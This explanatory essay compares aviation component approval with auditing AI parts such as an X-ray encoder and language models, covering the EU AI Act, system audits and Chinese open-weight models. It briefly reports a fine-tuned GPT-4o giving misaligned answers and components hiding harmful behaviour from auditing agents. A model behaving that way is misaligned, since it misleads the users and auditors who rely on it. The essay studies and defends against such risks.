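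This fits an encoder's maker better than the FAA's procedure does, because the maker may never see any of the hosts. Besides setting limits on the X-rays and scanners, a safety manual for the encoder could require a radiologist to check every report. This condition is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with the encoder. If the hospital later let the assistant send routine reports directly to patients, the approval would no longer apply, even though the encoder's file and inputs hadn't changed.

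### Where the comparison breaks down

Both industries developed these schemes for parts that engineers had designed to a specification. Learned components fit them to different degrees.

| What the schemes rely on | Frozen X-ray encoder | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements for the part | Simple ones, such as image size | Few that cover the content of its answers |
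| A complete list of permitted conditions | Possible for scanners and age groups, but not for everything an image might show | Impractical for open-ended questions |
| Isolation from other parts | The encoder can run separately, but the host depends on its output | Instructions, notes and tool descriptions share one text |
| A way to switch off unused functions | The host can ignore information it doesn't need | Unused abilities remain in the weights |
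| An unchanged part | Yes, while the hospital keeps the file | Often not, after fine-tuning or an update by the provider |

The fourth row is a familiar problem in aviation. A reusable component often has functions that the first aircraft needed but a later one doesn't, and the FAA requires suppliers to plan for this "deactivated code". A programmer can find the code and make sure nothing activates it. The hospital has no use for a language model's ability to write malicious software, but no section of the weights contains only that ability. The hospital can filter requests and answers, but this is a weaker safeguard than deactivating code.

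An acceptance letter would also save less work for a learned component than it does in aviation. The aviation integrator's remaining tests are demanding, but they mostly cover things engineers can specify, such as timing and memory. The integrator of a learned component has to repeat the tests of behaviour, which were the hardest part of the original audit.

Both industries have begun to adapt their rules. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance", which means evidence about the training data, the training process, and the model's performance across a defined range of operating conditions. The paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval. For cars, the ISO/PAS 8800 specification, published in December 2024, also makes the training data part of the safety case. These approaches could work quite well for the encoder, but they offer much less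 for a general-purpose language model, whose training data and uses are too broad to specify in this way.

### Audits of whole AI systems

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for AI audits that examine how parts work together in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They began with 4,259 documents, including 1,443 duplicates, and kept 58. Of these, 38 (65.5 per cent) proposed or outlined a method instead of applying an existing one. Only 17 dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, the kinds that integrators are most likely to build from someone else's model.

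Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They attribute the crashes mainly to two failures of integration. Boeing updated the aircraft's control software and put it into service without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering the resulting errors. Aviation already had detailed approval rules, so a mature approval scheme does not guarantee safety. The second failure shows that the people who use a system are part of it, so the hospital's doctors would need to know when the assistant tends to be wrong.

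Davis and colleagues sort the audits by whether they examine connections between the parts of one AI system, the system's fit with its surroundings, or connections between several AI systems. The last kind was the least developed. Auditors usually assessed the supplier's model and the integrator's product separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other.

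Few of the audits measured anything specific to integration. Six covered whether the connections between parts were compatible, five whether a process had all the pieces it needed, and four whether someone had clear authority over decisions. Some were presented as system audits but measured only the model. One such audit, of software that classifies skin cancer, reported measures such as the share of cancers the model detected. Davis and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor" and that most of the audits had no independent outsider in that role.

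The search dates from November 2024, so the review misses two years of rapid growth in AI agents. It also excluded formal standards and probably underrepresents work inside companies. The low numbers are therefore better evidence about published research than about current practice.

Practitioners seem to worry about suppliers more than researchers have. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 audit requirements from 74 publications and showed them to 128 practitioners. The practitioners agreed with most of them, and their comments led the researchers to add one that had not come from the publications, about external components and dependence on suppliers.

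In one audit in the review, a radiologist and a data scientist sat together and read every case that an AI system got wrong. The hospital could do the same. This takes hours, but the radiologist can recognise a dangerous mistake and the data scientist may be able to trace it to a component.

### What the EU AI Act asks of suppliers

The EU's AI Act has no procedure for approving an encoder or an adapter by itself. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, and most of those duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A hospital that assembled its own assistant would probably be the provider. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide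 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 25 requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The medical software company would therefore have to help the hospital show that the adapter is suitable. Suppliers that publish a component under a free, open-source licence don't have this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the hospital downloads an open-source encoder, it may have to rely on whatever the maker has published.

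Article 53 separately requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that plan to build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the required contents, which include the forms of input and output, the technical requirements for integration, and information about the training data. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The documentation could save the hospital's auditor time, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe for reading X-rays.

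Davis and colleagues object that the Act focuses on general-purpose models and barely covers the systems that people build with them. They count only two duties that apply directly to general-purpose systems: marking outputs as artificial and cooperating with the authorities. But a system built for a high-risk use must also meet the high-risk rules, so the gap mainly affects products built for other uses.

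### When a modifier becomes responsible

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation can take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A clinic that used a general office chatbot to diagnose patients could become a provider this way without changing the model's weights. This rule is sensible because a new use can matter more than a change to the model.

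A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. According to legal research that Davis and colleagues cite, it is still unclear when an integrator's changes are significant enough to trigger legal duties.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models suggest that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. Training a small adapter might take 10¹⁹, which is 1/100,000 of the threshold.

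This test spares adapter makers the paperwork of a large AI company, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. An auditor should therefore not assume a modification is minor just because it falls below the legal threshold.

The Act also allows some changes planned in advance, much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Under Article 43, a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning in use doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider defined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation also has to explain how the system will continue to comply.

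Most of these rules do not apply yet. The duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including the one on agreements with suppliers. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives both dates. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's assistant if it counts as a medical device, though the assistant would already have to comply with medical device law. Until then, a hospital that wants a supplier's help should write that into the purchase contract.

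### Auditing the company as well as the model

Some proposed outside audits would examine the company that makes a model as well as the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws conclusions about the whole system or organisation. The proposed audits would also cover computing hardware, information security, and how the company makes decisions about safety.

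The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The second requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An approval certificate for a language model should state the audit's level of assurance, because a hospital might otherwise read a first-level audit as proof that the developer hid nothing.

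The paper also proposes that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. This resembles the FAA's rule that any change to a component voids its letter, but it would also cover changes outside the component. Periodic examinations would cover things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, while automated monitoring would track changes in the service.

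Companies that pay their own auditors may look for lenient ones. The paper suggests standard contracts to prevent this. It also proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of public companies in the United States. The success of these proposals would depend on whether anyone required the audits. One suggestion is that governments require them when buying AI for fields such as health. For example, a public hospital could start by asking for an audit report in its next tender.

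The audits would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. A developer that connects a new model to its own code and research computers is also an integrator, and the model could cause harm before any customer sees it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. Developers still choose most of the tests themselves, so an outside auditor could usefully check whether a company finishes its review before its staff start using the model.

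### Chinese models in American products

In the United States, politicians have proposed judging some components by where they come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese models with downloadable weights. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) says that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

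A component's origin can be relevant evidence, because tests are poor at finding hidden behaviour. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent catches 56 per cent of harmful components. If it were used to decide which components to approve, and 1 in 1,000 submissions were harmful, about 1 in 2,250 approved components would be harmful. If 1 in 100 submissions from some group of makers were harmful, about 1 in 224 of that group's approved components would be. The agent would have to catch about 96 per cent of the group's harmful components to bring that rate back to 1 in 2,250. These shares of harmful submissions are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones for any country.

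Even if the difference were real, it would be a better reason for a stricter audit than for automatic rejection. Nationality is also a rough substitute for facts that an auditor can sometimes check, such as who trained the model, on what data, and under whose control. A ban might miss many of the components it was meant to cover. An American company could fine-tune a Chinese base model and sell the result under its own name, so a buyer would need reliable records of what every component was built from to apply the rule.

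The alternatives can be harder to audit. If the hospital replaced a downloaded Chinese model with an American one that it could only rent, it could no longer keep the exact file that passed its tests, and it would have to send its questions to another company. Access to a rented American model can also end without notice. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial company, suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude, which disrupted more than 60 accounts.

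The chairs' warning about slow removal is harder to dismiss because it applies even if no one finds anything wrong with the models. A government could ban a component that had passed every test, and a product built closely around it might take years to change. The hospital can prepare by recording the base model behind each component and periodically testing its assistant with a replacement.
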